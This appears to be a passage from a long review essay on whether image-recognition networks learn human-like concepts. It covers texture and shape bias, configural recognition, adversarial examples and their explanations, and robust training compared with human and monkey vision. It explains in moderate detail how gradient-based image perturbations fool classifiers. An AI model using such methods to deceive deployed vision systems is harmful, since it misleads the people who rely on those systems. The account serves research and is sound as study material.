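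The evidence against texture bias is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In a separate check, a filter nearly identical to the one used for smoothing left about half of the measured texture in place, so a network that still did well may have been using the remaining texture. Even so, smoothing lowered the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about a fifth and people's by only about a fiftieth. That network depended on texture more than people do, although it depended even more on small parts.

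Part of the dispute is about what the word "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture crowded with bottles as a bottle texture, but each bottle in it also has a local shape. Both experiments support the narrower claim that older networks relied heavily on small details that people can often do without.

Burgert and colleagues also trained the same design on other kinds of image. Networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, while those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. A field of crops has no characteristic outline, so texture is a sensible cue there. This again suggests that networks learn whichever cues separate the labels they are given.

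People kept nearly all their accuracy when the nine large pieces were out of order. Neither people nor networks need an object's overall arrangement to recognise it in most photographs, so testing whether they can use that arrangement requires images in which it is the only clue.

### Recognising how parts are arranged

Doshi and colleagues made such images with a picture generator. Each is a visual anagram, made of 16 square pieces that form one animal, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different animal, such as an elephant, in another. Because both pictures contain the same pieces, a network can't tell them apart by their local texture.

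A network's configural shape score was the percentage of the 72 pairs in which it named both animals correctly. Guessing among the nine possible animals would give (1/9)², or about 1.2%. Becoming insensitive to texture can raise a network's shape bias, but not this score.

BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, which suggests that details at the joins between pieces are not enough to find the answers. ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. A vision transformer trained on labelled images scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, a transformer trained to match images with text, scored 77.8%, although the two were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 76.4% and 75.0%. One version of DINOv2 scored 61.1%, and the best networks approached human performance.

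The comparison between the two transformers is not quite even, because SigLIP chose among written category names while the other used its ImageNet labels. But EVA-CLIP, another network trained on images and text, also scored 77.8% using ImageNet labels, so this difference can't explain the whole gap.

Training on repainted photographs or adversarial examples greatly increased shape bias but barely changed the configural score. Across the 86 networks, the two scores had a correlation of 0.64, so each explained about 41% of the variance in the other. A network can favour shape when shape and texture conflict and still be poor at combining parts into a whole, while another may use both texture and the arrangement of parts well. Only a high configural score shows that a network can recognise a dog from how its parts fit together.

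Doshi and colleagues also looked at how the successful networks achieved their configural scores. Vision transformers repeatedly combine information from different patches of an image. When the team restricted each patch in DINOv2's middle layers to information from patches one or two steps away, the network's configural score dropped sharply. Restricting each patch to information from more distant patches made little difference.

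ResNet-50's final layer represented two pictures made from the same pieces as more alike than two pictures of the same animal. In the final layers of the EVA-CLIP network, pictures of the same animal were more alike and sharing pieces no longer mattered, which is much closer to having a concept of a wolf. The test is narrow, since all the pictures came from one generator and showed animals. Still, the configural score predicted other abilities better than shape bias did. Its correlation with reliance on the object over the background was 0.76, compared with 0.32 for shape bias.

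These results support the defence that early networks were narrow learners, because networks with richer training did not fail in the same way. They are weaker evidence that every capable learner would reach human concepts. SigLIP and EVA-CLIP learned from human-written text, which could have taught them human groupings. DINOv2 is better evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis because it learned without text or labels, though still from pictures that people chose to take.

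### Is texture bias universal?

Not all vision models have a texture bias, although some recent papers describe it as a general property. ViT-22B and the three image generators scored between 87% and 99% on shape bias. The background texture in the cue-conflict images can't account for such high scores, because it makes texture answers more likely. Doshi and colleagues write in their abstract that contemporary models "primarily harvest local texture cues", which fits ResNet-50 but not the best networks in their own experiments.

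*BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026) makes the stronger claim that the drop in accuracy from full-colour pictures to plain silhouettes is "universal across architectures". It tested how well 26 vision-language models named objects in both, and the results vary too much to support that claim. On 1,160 Pokémon characters, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 78.2% to 23.0% and GPT-4.1 from 79.0% to 49.5%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell only from 65.1% to 53.1%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at about 27%. Sixteen open-weight models averaged 41.4% on ImageNet photographs and 6.2% on their silhouettes. On a collection of thin objects, the same models averaged 47.5% on the full-colour pictures and 46.5% on the silhouettes.

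Even the large drops can't be attributed to texture alone, because a silhouette also lacks colour, shading and background. It lacks the contours inside an object too, which Geirhos and colleagues counted as part of its shape. The silhouettes were at most 200 pixels across, and Baranwal and colleagues acknowledge that low resolution may have caused some of the errors. They had no comparable human results for the whole collection, but report that dedicated fans can name about 70% of the first generation of characters and hardly any of the later ones. A model that names more than half of all 1,160 characters from their silhouettes can clearly use shape.

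### Evidence from recent multimodal models

Nobody appears to have published a test of shape against texture on the leading multimodal models of late 2026. The closest work is *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026), which tested open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families on seven other conflicts between cues. One combined the broad, blurred forms of one object with the fine detail of another. People named the object in the broad forms 79.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for InternVL3.5-8B, 55.8% for Qwen3.5-9B and 44.1% for Gemma-4-12B.

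These models therefore gave more weight to fine detail than people did. But fine detail includes sharp outlines as well as texture, and people's choices in such tests depend on the size of the picture and how far away they view it from. Asking the models in writing to use the broad forms raised the figure to no more than 68%. Training a few extra inputs to the vision component, while leaving the rest of the model unchanged, raised it much higher. The models could therefore base their answers on the broad forms, although a written request did not make them do so reliably.

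*The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities* (Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) tested how models extend a new concept. In one task, models saw a green cube called a "dax" and a yellow sphere called a "fep", and were then asked about a yellow cube. Calling it a dax means going by shape, and calling it a fep means going by colour. Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT moderately preferred shape overall, though the strength and sometimes the direction of the preference varied with the model and the task. People also tend to extend new words by shape from an early age. The experiment comes closer to testing how a concept groups new cases than naming familiar objects does, but it used plain toy shapes and did not vary their texture.

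## Why do tiny image changes fool networks?

An adversarial example can look exactly like an ordinary photograph, whereas anyone can see that a cue-conflict image is odd. A network that correctly labels a photograph "dog" may label a slightly altered copy "frog" with high confidence, even though a person can't tell the two apart. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the values in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and GoogLeNet then labelled it a gibbon. They thought such failures showed that classifiers were not learning "the true underlying concepts" behind the labels.

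Later research suggests that some adversarial examples exploit patterns that help predict the label but that people can't see. Others seem to result from quirks of a single network.

### How small changes add up

A colour picture of 32 by 32 points consists of 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1. Suppose an attacker may move each value up or down by 8/255, or about 3% of the full range. Suppose also that the network's score for "dog" is a weighted sum of these values and that every weight has a size of 0.01, some positive and some negative. The attacker raises each value with a negative weight and lowers each value with a positive one, so every change reduces the score. The total reduction is

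3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

If the attacker chose the directions at random, most of the changes would cancel out. What remains typically grows with the square root of the number of values:

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

A score of 0.5 in favour of "dog" would easily survive the random changes, but the coordinated ones would reverse it. The coordinated change moves the score √3,072, or about 55, times as much as the typical random one. For a picture of 224 by 224 points, the ratio is 388, and it keeps growing with picture size.

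In a deep network the attacker has no single list of weights to consult, but can calculate how the network's error would respond to a small change in each input value. This is the calculation that training uses to adjust the weights, applied to the picture instead. Goodfellow and colleagues' method moves every value by the same amount in whichever direction raises the error:

*η* = *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*J*)

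where *η* is the change to the picture, *ε* is the size of the change to each value, and ∇ₓ*J* is the slope of the error with respect to the picture. On altered handwritten digits, one network's error rate was 89.4%. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error rate of such a network to 17.9%, but training on digits with random noise of the same size left it between 86% and 90%. The cancellation in the second sum explains why noise gives so little protection.

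Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, that networks fail because they behave too much like weighted sums, is incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how networks' outputs change along different directions and found that the change was unusually far from linear along adversarial ones. The explanation also takes the weights as given, so it shows how an attacker can exploit thousands of small weights but not why training would attach weight to patterns too faint for people to see.

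### Faint patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that training does so because the patterns work. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number, scaled to average zero. With two categories, let *y* be +1 for dogs and −1 for frogs. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

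average of *y* · *f*(*x*) ≥ *ρ*, for some *ρ* > 0

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst allowed change *δ* to each picture:

average of the minimum over *δ* of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≥ *γ*, for some *γ* > 0

Suppose two features both average 0.5 on the first measure. If an attacker can shift one of them by at most 0.1, it still averages at least 0.4 and is robust. If the attacker can shift the other by 2, its average falls to −1.5, which strongly indicates the wrong category. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy on unaltered pictures, so nothing in it favors the robust feature.

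To test whether real photographs contain useful features of the second kind, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten categories. They altered each training photograph slightly, until an ordinary network put it in the next category on the list, then labelled it with that category. To a person, every label in the new training set looked wrong. For example, a photograph that still looked like a dog was now labelled "frog".

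They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The new network was right 43.7% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. If it had learned from what people can see, it would have called dogs frogs and got nearly everything wrong. It had learned to recognise frogs from the faint patterns that the attack had added to pictures of dogs. A second version of the experiment chose the new category at random instead of always using the next one.

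| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, next category as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The result also suggests why an adversarial example built for one network often fools others, including networks of different designs. If the networks all learn the same faint patterns from the same kind of data, changing those patterns will mislead them all. Ilyas and colleagues trained five designs on the altered photographs. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these photographs.

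Their mathematical model traces the problem to a mismatch between two measures of distance. Suppose dogs and frogs differ in two independent ways. On a visible measure, dogs average +1 and frogs −1, with a standard deviation of 1. On a faint measure, they average +0.05 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The two measures separate the categories equally well, and the most accurate classifier combines them as

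score = visible + 20 × faint

The classifier then gives a shift of 0.1 on the faint measure the same weight as a shift of 2 on the visible one, treating each as the full distance from a typical dog to a typical frog. This is the best policy on unaltered pictures. But the 0.1 shift is tiny, both to human eyes and relative to the limit on the attacker's changes.

To a classifier, a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural than any other pattern that predicts the label equally well, so Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "human" phenomenon. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the finding to medical images. Nonrobust features can also cause mistakes without an attack. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test photographs on which these features mislead ordinary networks and robust networks do better.

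### Features of the data or faults in a network?

Several researchers repeated and extended the experiments within months. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network trained only on unaltered photographs with wrong labels can still learn to classify ordinary photographs, if the wrong labels are another network's mistakes. This makes the result of Ilyas and colleagues a special case of a more general effect. In their reply, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agreed and gave an example. If a moderately good network calls a horse on green grass a frog, the next network learns from that mistake that frogs go with green backgrounds, which is partly true.

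A more serious worry was that the attack might have added faint traces of ordinary, visible features to the pictures. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested this by training a simple classifier that could use only robust features. Trained on the version with random labels, the classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, so visible features explain some of the result for that version. Trained on the version that always used the next category as the label, it reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7% result from that second version is therefore better evidence for useful patterns that people can't see.

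Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that other adversarial examples contain no such patterns. Nakkiran searched for image changes that fool one network while ten others, trained in the same way from different random starting weights, still classify the image correctly. These changes fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas changes from a standard attack fooled a newly trained network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the mislabelling experiment with these pictures, the new network got only 2.5% of ordinary photographs right. It had mostly learned to match the visible contents to the wrong labels, such as calling dogs frogs.

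Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples, not all, come from useful features, so repairing individual networks won't remove the problem. They also saw Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer, since other networks learned nothing from adversarial examples that fool only one network.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) estimated how common each type is. For each network they attacked, they trained four more from different starting weights and measured how much the altered picture changed the four networks' average answer. A score near 0 means the average barely changed, so the attack exploited a quirk of its target. A score near 1 means the four networks responded to the altered picture as if it came from the new category. The weakest attacks often exploited quirks, while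 stronger ones mostly changed features that all the networks used.

The quirks were also fragile. Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated or recoloured the altered pictures. Adversarial examples built to fool only one network returned to their correct label about 86% of the time, while ordinary adversarial examples kept the false label about 95% of the time. We can learn little from such fragile errors about how a network groups things in the world. The shared features are a more serious difference between networks and people.

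Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that any truly useful feature should also help networks trained in other ways, including networks that learn without labels. To test whether non-robust features do, they built one version of CIFAR-10 containing only an ordinary network's non-robust features and another containing only a robust network's features. They trained networks on each version by four methods: naming the category, matching two altered views of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They then divided each network's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with the original photographs.

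The lowest of the four ratios was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust features, although the non-robust features worked well for networks trained to name categories. Adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs trained by the same method, but poorly between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

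This result weakens a possible counterexample to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that many networks independently discover faint patterns that people do not. If these patterns are useful mainly to networks trained by one method, they reflect that method more than the structure of the world. Networks trained in all four ways, by contrast, could use the robust features. But networks that learn without labels are also vulnerable, though to different adversarial examples. So the training method seems to affect which invisible patterns a network relies on more than whether it relies on any.

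It is also unclear what the useful patterns are. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the question of whether they are real features of the world or artifacts. For example, a by-product of how cameras or image files record fur could help predict "dog" in every photograph without being a property of dogs. The mislabelling experiment can show only that the patterns recur in new photographs from the same collection.

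### Too many features for too few units

According to a newer theory, tiny image changes fool networks because of how the networks store features. In a layer with *n* units, each feature corresponds to a direction in an *n*-dimensional space. If the layer has to represent more than *n* features, the directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature also slightly activates others. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. It works well on ordinary pictures, where few features are active at once and the interference is small.

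Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that attackers exploit the interference between features. If 100 features each overlap with the "dog" feature by 0.1, activating one of them by 0.1 changes the "dog" feature by only 0.01, but activating all 100 by that amount in the right directions changes it by 1. These small changes add up just as small changes to pixels do, and an attacker can repeat the process at every layer. The features involved may have nothing to do with dogs, which would explain why adversarial changes look like noise.

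Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on very small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. When the features were rarer, the networks packed more of them together, which generally made the networks easier to attack. Training on adversarial examples reduced the packing. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) finds that adversarially trained networks drop non-robust features, and suggests this is because those features cause the most harmful interference.

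The evidence from full-sized networks is weaker, because nobody knows all the features in a real network or how to directly vary how tightly they are packed. Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly in ResNet-18 by training a second program to rebuild each layer's activity from a few features at a time. The program made smaller errors for more robust versions of the network, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition.

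If superposition is the main cause, adversarial examples reveal less about a network's concepts than they seem to. A network could have a feature that groups dogs as a person does and still fail because an attacker changed that feature's activation through other features that overlap with it. Gorton and Lewis can also explain the mislabelling result this way, since the added patterns would be mixtures of traces from useful features. No experiment has yet distinguished the two explanations in a large network, and both may be partly right.

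### All the images a network calls a cat

These studies started from real photographs and looked at what lay nearby. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, asked a broader question: of all possible pictures, which does a network confidently call a cat? They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for "cat" and define it as every picture *x* for which

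*p*(cat | *x*) > 0.9

where *p* is the probability that the network gives to "cat". To find members of the set, they started with a picture of random noise and adjusted its values step by step to raise the probability, stopping once it passed 0.9. They repeated this from many random starting points.

They then estimated the set's dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which its members vary. One estimate, the participation ratio, uses the variances *λ*₁, *λ*₂ and so on along perpendicular directions chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible:

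dimension = (Σ *λ*ⱼ)² / Σ *λ*ⱼ²

If the pictures vary equally in three directions and not at all in others, the result is 3. If the variances are 8, 1 and 1, the result is 100/66, or about 1.5, because one direction dominates.

The second estimate compares each picture's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours in the sample. In a set with *d* dimensions, the second neighbour is more than *μ* times as far away as the first for a fraction *μ*^(−*d*) of the pictures. For *μ* = 1.5, that fraction is 44% in two dimensions but only 0.03% in 20. For sets with many dimensions, this method needs an impractical number of samples and gives only a lower bound.

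The participation ratios were very different for networks and for natural photographs of the same things.

| Network | Values per picture | Network's category | Natural photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
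| CLIP, larger pictures of rooms and other scenes | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

The second method gave at least 500 dimensions for the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's categories and about 20 for the photographs. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, which is why the paper's title refers to "exponential misalignment". If each dimension allowed only two distinguishable settings, 20 dimensions would give about a million pictures, while 3,060 dimensions would give a number with more than 900 digits.

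### Why every picture is close to every category

A set that varies in nearly every direction leaves few places in the space of pictures that are far from it. Salvatore and colleagues worked this out for a simplified category in the shape of an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, with *d* dimensions inside a space of *D* dimensions. The average squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is approximately

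(*D* − *d*)/6 + max(0, √(*d*/6) − *R*)²

where *R* is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The first term covers the directions in which the category has no extent at all, so a picture can't get any closer by moving within the category. With *D* = 3,072, it is about 509 when *d* is 20 and only 2 when *d* is 3,060. The second term is small if the ellipsoid is wide enough. In their simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50 as the number of dimensions rose, while two random pictures are 512 apart on the same scale.

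If the "cat" set passes close to almost every picture, it also passes close to photographs of dogs and trucks, so a small change is enough to move one of those photographs into the set. The same reasoning applies to every other category. Salvatore and colleagues found that distances from natural photographs were only slightly smaller than distances from random noise.

They tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from 0% to more than 70%. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network still labels correctly when strong attacks may change each value by up to 8/255. The more robust networks had categories with fewer dimensions, and those categories were further from random pictures, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce the number of dimensions. Pictures sampled from most of the categories looked like noise. A few from the most robust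 networks looked like a horse, a dog or a deer, and these came from categories with unusually few dimensions, between 80 and 140 in one network. The next section discusses whether robust training gives networks human categories more generally.

The sampling method makes these correlations weaker evidence than they seem. Every search began at a random point and stopped as soon as the network was confident. If a network is easy to fool, the search stops close to where it started, so the sampled pictures are still nearly random noise. Random noise varies about equally in all 3,072 directions, so a short search distance automatically produces a high participation ratio. The measured dimension therefore partly reflects how easy the network is to fool, and can't on its own show that high dimension makes it easy to fool. The samples do show directly that almost any starting point has a picture nearby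 that the network classifies as a cat with high confidence.

Another problem with the CLIP results is the threshold used. CLIP gives each picture and caption a similarity score, and Salvatore and colleagues counted a picture as a cat only if it scored at least 0.6. Natural photographs of cats score only about 0.3, and white noise about 0.25, so the set they measured contains only pictures that score far higher than any real photograph of a cat would. Sets for meaningful captions had about the same dimension as the set for a string of random letters. This is good evidence that an optimiser can push CLIP's score very high with meaningless pictures, but weaker evidence about which pictures CLIP would call a cat in normal use, where it selects the best of several captions.

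### Is the comparison with people fair?

Salvatore and colleagues sampled from everything a network calls a cat, but for people they used photographs of cats. A person would also recognise a cat in a line drawing, a silhouette, a photograph tinted green, or the cue-conflict image of a cat with elephant skin. None of these is among the natural photographs, so the estimate of 10 or 20 dimensions must be too low for the human category.

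Strictly speaking, the human category also has all 3,072 dimensions, because a clear photograph of a cat is still a picture of a cat after any of its pixel values changes by an invisible amount. A person and a network can differ only in how far an image can move through the space before their answer changes, and in how much of the space the category covers.

The participation ratio changes fairly little with this kind of tolerance. Suppose the values in cat photographs have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the photographs have a participation ratio of 10. Blending every photograph half and half with random noise, which would leave many of the cats recognisable, raises the ratio only to about 54. Drawings and odd colours would raise it further, by an unknown amount. They seem unlikely to bring it anywhere near 3,060, but the gap between people and the most robust networks, whose ratio is about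 250, could be much smaller than it appears in the table.

Nobody has sampled the human category of cats the way Salvatore and colleagues sampled the networks'. An experimenter would have to start with noise and adjust it until a person reported seeing a cat, and repeat this thousands of times. The more convincing comparison needs no estimate of dimension. It is extremely easy to find pictures that look like static to people but that the networks confidently label as cats.

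A network can agree with people on nearly every photograph even if most of the images it would place in a category are noise, because a camera would almost never produce those images. The rival to the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts this pattern. The difference between the network's category and the human concept would matter in practice wherever something searches for inputs that the network rates highly, as an attacker does.

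### Can altered images mislead people?

People might be vulnerable to small image changes too, if somebody knew which ones to make. An attacker can calculate the worst change for a network because every weight is available. Nobody can do that for a brain, so experimenters have had to use changes calculated for networks.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, made image changes that fooled ten networks at once, hoping they would also fool people. The researchers first blurred the networks' input towards the edges, as the eye does. In the experiment, 38 people saw each picture for about 65 milliseconds, followed by bursts of visual noise, and chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. Because the exposure was so short, people made mistakes even on unaltered pictures, which made small effects detectable.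 It also left the brain little time to use feedback from later visual areas.

Elsayed and colleagues included two important controls. In one, they turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the picture, which damages the picture about as much without pointing to the wrong category. In the other, both answers were wrong. For example, people saw an aeroplane with changes that pushed networks towards "dog", and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". If the changes only made pictures harder to see, they would not affect which wrong answer people chose. The adversarial changes did influence people's choices, so some of the patterns that move networks towards a category seem to move hurried people in the same direction.

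The changes made by Elsayed and colleagues were much larger than the ones that fool networks. They altered each value by up to 32/255, enough for people to notice, although someone with unlimited time would still name the original object. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, measure the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. Changing one pixel from black to white counts as 1.73. The changes made by Elsayed and colleagues come to 48.7, and those in a 2020 study of primates by Yuan and colleagues come to between 21 and 43. Guo and colleagues note that a change above 20 is enough to paste another object into the picture. These experiments therefore leave open whether invisible changes affect people.

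### Small changes and single neurons

Guo and colleagues looked for much smaller effects in the brain itself. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's IT cortex and built a computer model of the sites from a robust network. They used the model to design image changes that should raise or lower each site's firing rate as much as possible. They then showed the monkey the original and altered pictures and retrained the model on the responses. After six days of this, the smallest changes had 2.7 times the effect they had on the second day.

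All the sites responded to changes of size 1. Spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of this size shifts each pixel value by less than one level out of 255. When 50 people tried to tell whether two pictures shown in quick succession were identical, they detected changes of this size 51% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

To compare neurons with network units, the team measured the sensitivity of each as the largest response change that a tiny image change caused, divided by the normal variation in its responses to unaltered images. Units in an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the IT sites, but units in two robust networks were slightly less sensitive than the sites. The neurons' true sensitivity must be higher than measured, because the attacks on them relied on an imperfect model, while the attacks on the networks used the actual weights.

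Slightly larger changes could overturn a site's preferences. One site responded weakly to dogs, but a change of about 2.5 to a picture of a dog made the site fire as strongly as it did for its preferred category. With changes of size 10, pictures from the least preferred categories drove the sites to an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their preferred categories. The altered pictures usually looked nothing like the preferred category.

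IT neurons are susceptible to adversarial changes, but nobody has shown that changes this small alter what a monkey or a person recognises. Guo and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Primate recognition may be less robust than it seems, since nobody has tried as persistently to find images that alter behaviour. Or the brain may correct the errors by combining the responses of many neurons, either within IT cortex or in a later area. A change designed for one site won't necessarily shift the responses at hundreds of others in the way needed for a dog to be recognised as something else.

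The experiment compared single neurons with single network units, so it does not show that robust networks recognise objects as reliably as monkeys do. A network's classifications can change under attack even if its individual units respond steadily. One of the most robust classifiers that Salvatore and colleagues examined still failed on 29% of CIFAR-10 pictures under attack.

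## Do robust networks categorise as people do?

A robust network keeps its answer when someone makes a small change to the image. Most networks are made robust by adversarial training, which removes the benefit of relying on faint patterns that an attacker can easily reverse. The resulting networks do rely to some extent on the features people use, as researchers had hoped. But in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) found more than a thousand images on which leading robust networks give conflicting answers with high confidence while people mostly agree.

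### Training against an attacker

Before each adjustment of the weights, adversarial training searches for the small change to the photograph that raises the error most. It then adjusts the weights so that the network still gives the altered photograph its correct label. The aim is to find the weights *θ* that minimise

average of max over *δ* of *J*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*), with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

where *x* is a photograph, *y* its correct label, *J* the error, *δ* the attacker's change and *ε* the limit on its size. The search has to start afresh every time, because the network's weak points move as its weights change. This makes training slow. A robust ResNet-50 took about eight days on four powerful graphics processors.

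The formula penalises a network for giving different answers to two nearly identical pictures of a dog, but not for treating a dog and a patch of static as the same thing. A network could therefore become very robust and still group images in ways no person would.

### Changes that alter what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used both robust and ordinary networks to find image changes that affect people. They showed 119 people altered photographs, each for a fifth of a second, and asked them to choose among nine categories, such as dog, frog and crab. They limited each change to 30 on the scale that Guo and colleagues used. A change of 30, spread evenly over the picture, shifts each colour value by about 20 levels out of 255. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart on the same scale.

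Image changes designed using an ordinary ResNet-50 hardly affected people's answers. When the changes came from a robust ResNet-50, about 90% of people's answers differed from the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Blending in a photograph from the target category, within the same size limit, had no effect. The results were much the same for viewing times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds.

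These changes are large enough to add another object to the picture, so a person who sees a frog in the altered photograph of a dog may be right that it now looks like a frog. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the network than about human error. It shows that changes that raise a robust network's score for "frog" often look like a frog to people too. The network had trained against changes of size 3, and the benefit extended to changes ten times as large. But people needed changes about twice as strong as a second robust network did before their answers shifted as much.

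Guo and colleagues used a robust network to design image changes for single sites in IT cortex. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues applied much the same method to groups of about ten sites in three monkeys. They tried to raise the activity of one site, or a chosen combination of sites, without disturbing the rest.

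In the clearest case, a site that fired between 54 and 294 times a second for the original photographs averaged 514 for the altered ones, while neighbouring sites changed little. Across four experiments with combinations of sites, the intended effect was about 2.5 times as large as the side effects. The network predicted a stronger and more selective effect than the monkeys showed, but that does not necessarily mean it was a poor model of IT cortex. When the team replaced the monkey with units from the same network in a simulation, the ratio of intended effect to side effects was still only about a fifth of what the fitted model predicted.

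All these changes came from a robust network, so the experiment can't show whether robustness made them work. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Prince and colleagues in which robust networks gave stronger control of neurons than ordinary ones. But controlling neurons doesn't show that a network categorises as people do. The altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals to Reznik and colleagues, who suggest that many patterns of IT activity may go with the same perception, though they did not test what the monkeys saw.

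### Classifiers that look at several resolutions

Other methods besides adversarial training can also produce changes that look meaningful. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) took inspiration from the eye, which constantly moves and sees most of a scene blurred. Their multi-resolution classifier receives four copies of each picture together, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, each with its own noise and small shifts in position and colour. It also combines predictions from its middle layers with the prediction from its last layer. An attack that changes the last layer's prediction from "dog" to "car" usually leaves the middle layers' predictions at "dog".

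When Fort and Lakshminarayanan altered pictures to change this classifier's answer, the results often made sense to a person. To turn a pear into apples, the search added an edge down the middle that split it into two round fruits. To turn a bicycle into a snake, it reused part of the frame as the snake's body. These changes were far larger than the standard 8/255 per pixel value, reaching up to 64/255 for the bicycle and 128/255 for the pear. The researchers showed examples but did not run an experiment with people.

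They proposed that a model whose adversarial changes usually look meaningful to people will also be robust. Their own classifier was a counterexample. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested it with stronger attacks in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. Its accuracy under attack fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10, and from 48% to 14% on a similar collection with 100 categories. These figures were corrected after Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the first version of the test allowed changes up to 20 times too large. Fort also observed that properly limited attacks often produce changes that make sense to people. Zhang and colleagues saw this in only some of their images.

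How an altered image looks also depends on the search method used to make it. Fort and Lakshminarayanan got recognisable apples, geysers and buildings out of ordinary classifiers and CLIP by adding up changes at many resolutions, with some noise and jitter. When they searched only at full resolution, without noise or jitter, the same kind of network produced images that looked like static. So a recognisable image is weak evidence that a network has a human concept, because the search method may be responsible for much of what makes the image recognisable.

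### Images that a network can't tell apart

A fairer test lets the network's own activity determine the image. *Metamers* are physically different inputs that a system treats as equivalent, *MAME* explains, whether the system is a person or a model. Two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow are a classic human example. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made them for networks. They took a photograph *x*, recorded the activity *f*(*x*) in one layer, and then adjusted a picture of random noise *x*′ until

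‖*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)‖ / ‖*f*(*x*)‖

was close to zero. Every later layer takes its input from the matched one, so the network must also give both images the same label. If the network ignores only what people ignore, a metamer of a dog should still look like a dog.

About 20 people in each experiment sorted metamers into 16 categories. They did well on metamers from early layers but were near chance on those from the last layers of ten ordinary networks, where many of the images looked like noise. They did no better with networks trained without labels, or with networks trained on repainted photographs to reduce their texture bias, so texture bias doesn't explain the failure.

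Adversarial training made the metamers clearly more recognisable in every version the team tried, while training with random changes of the same size did not. But people still recognised metamers from the late layers of adversarially trained networks less well than natural photographs.

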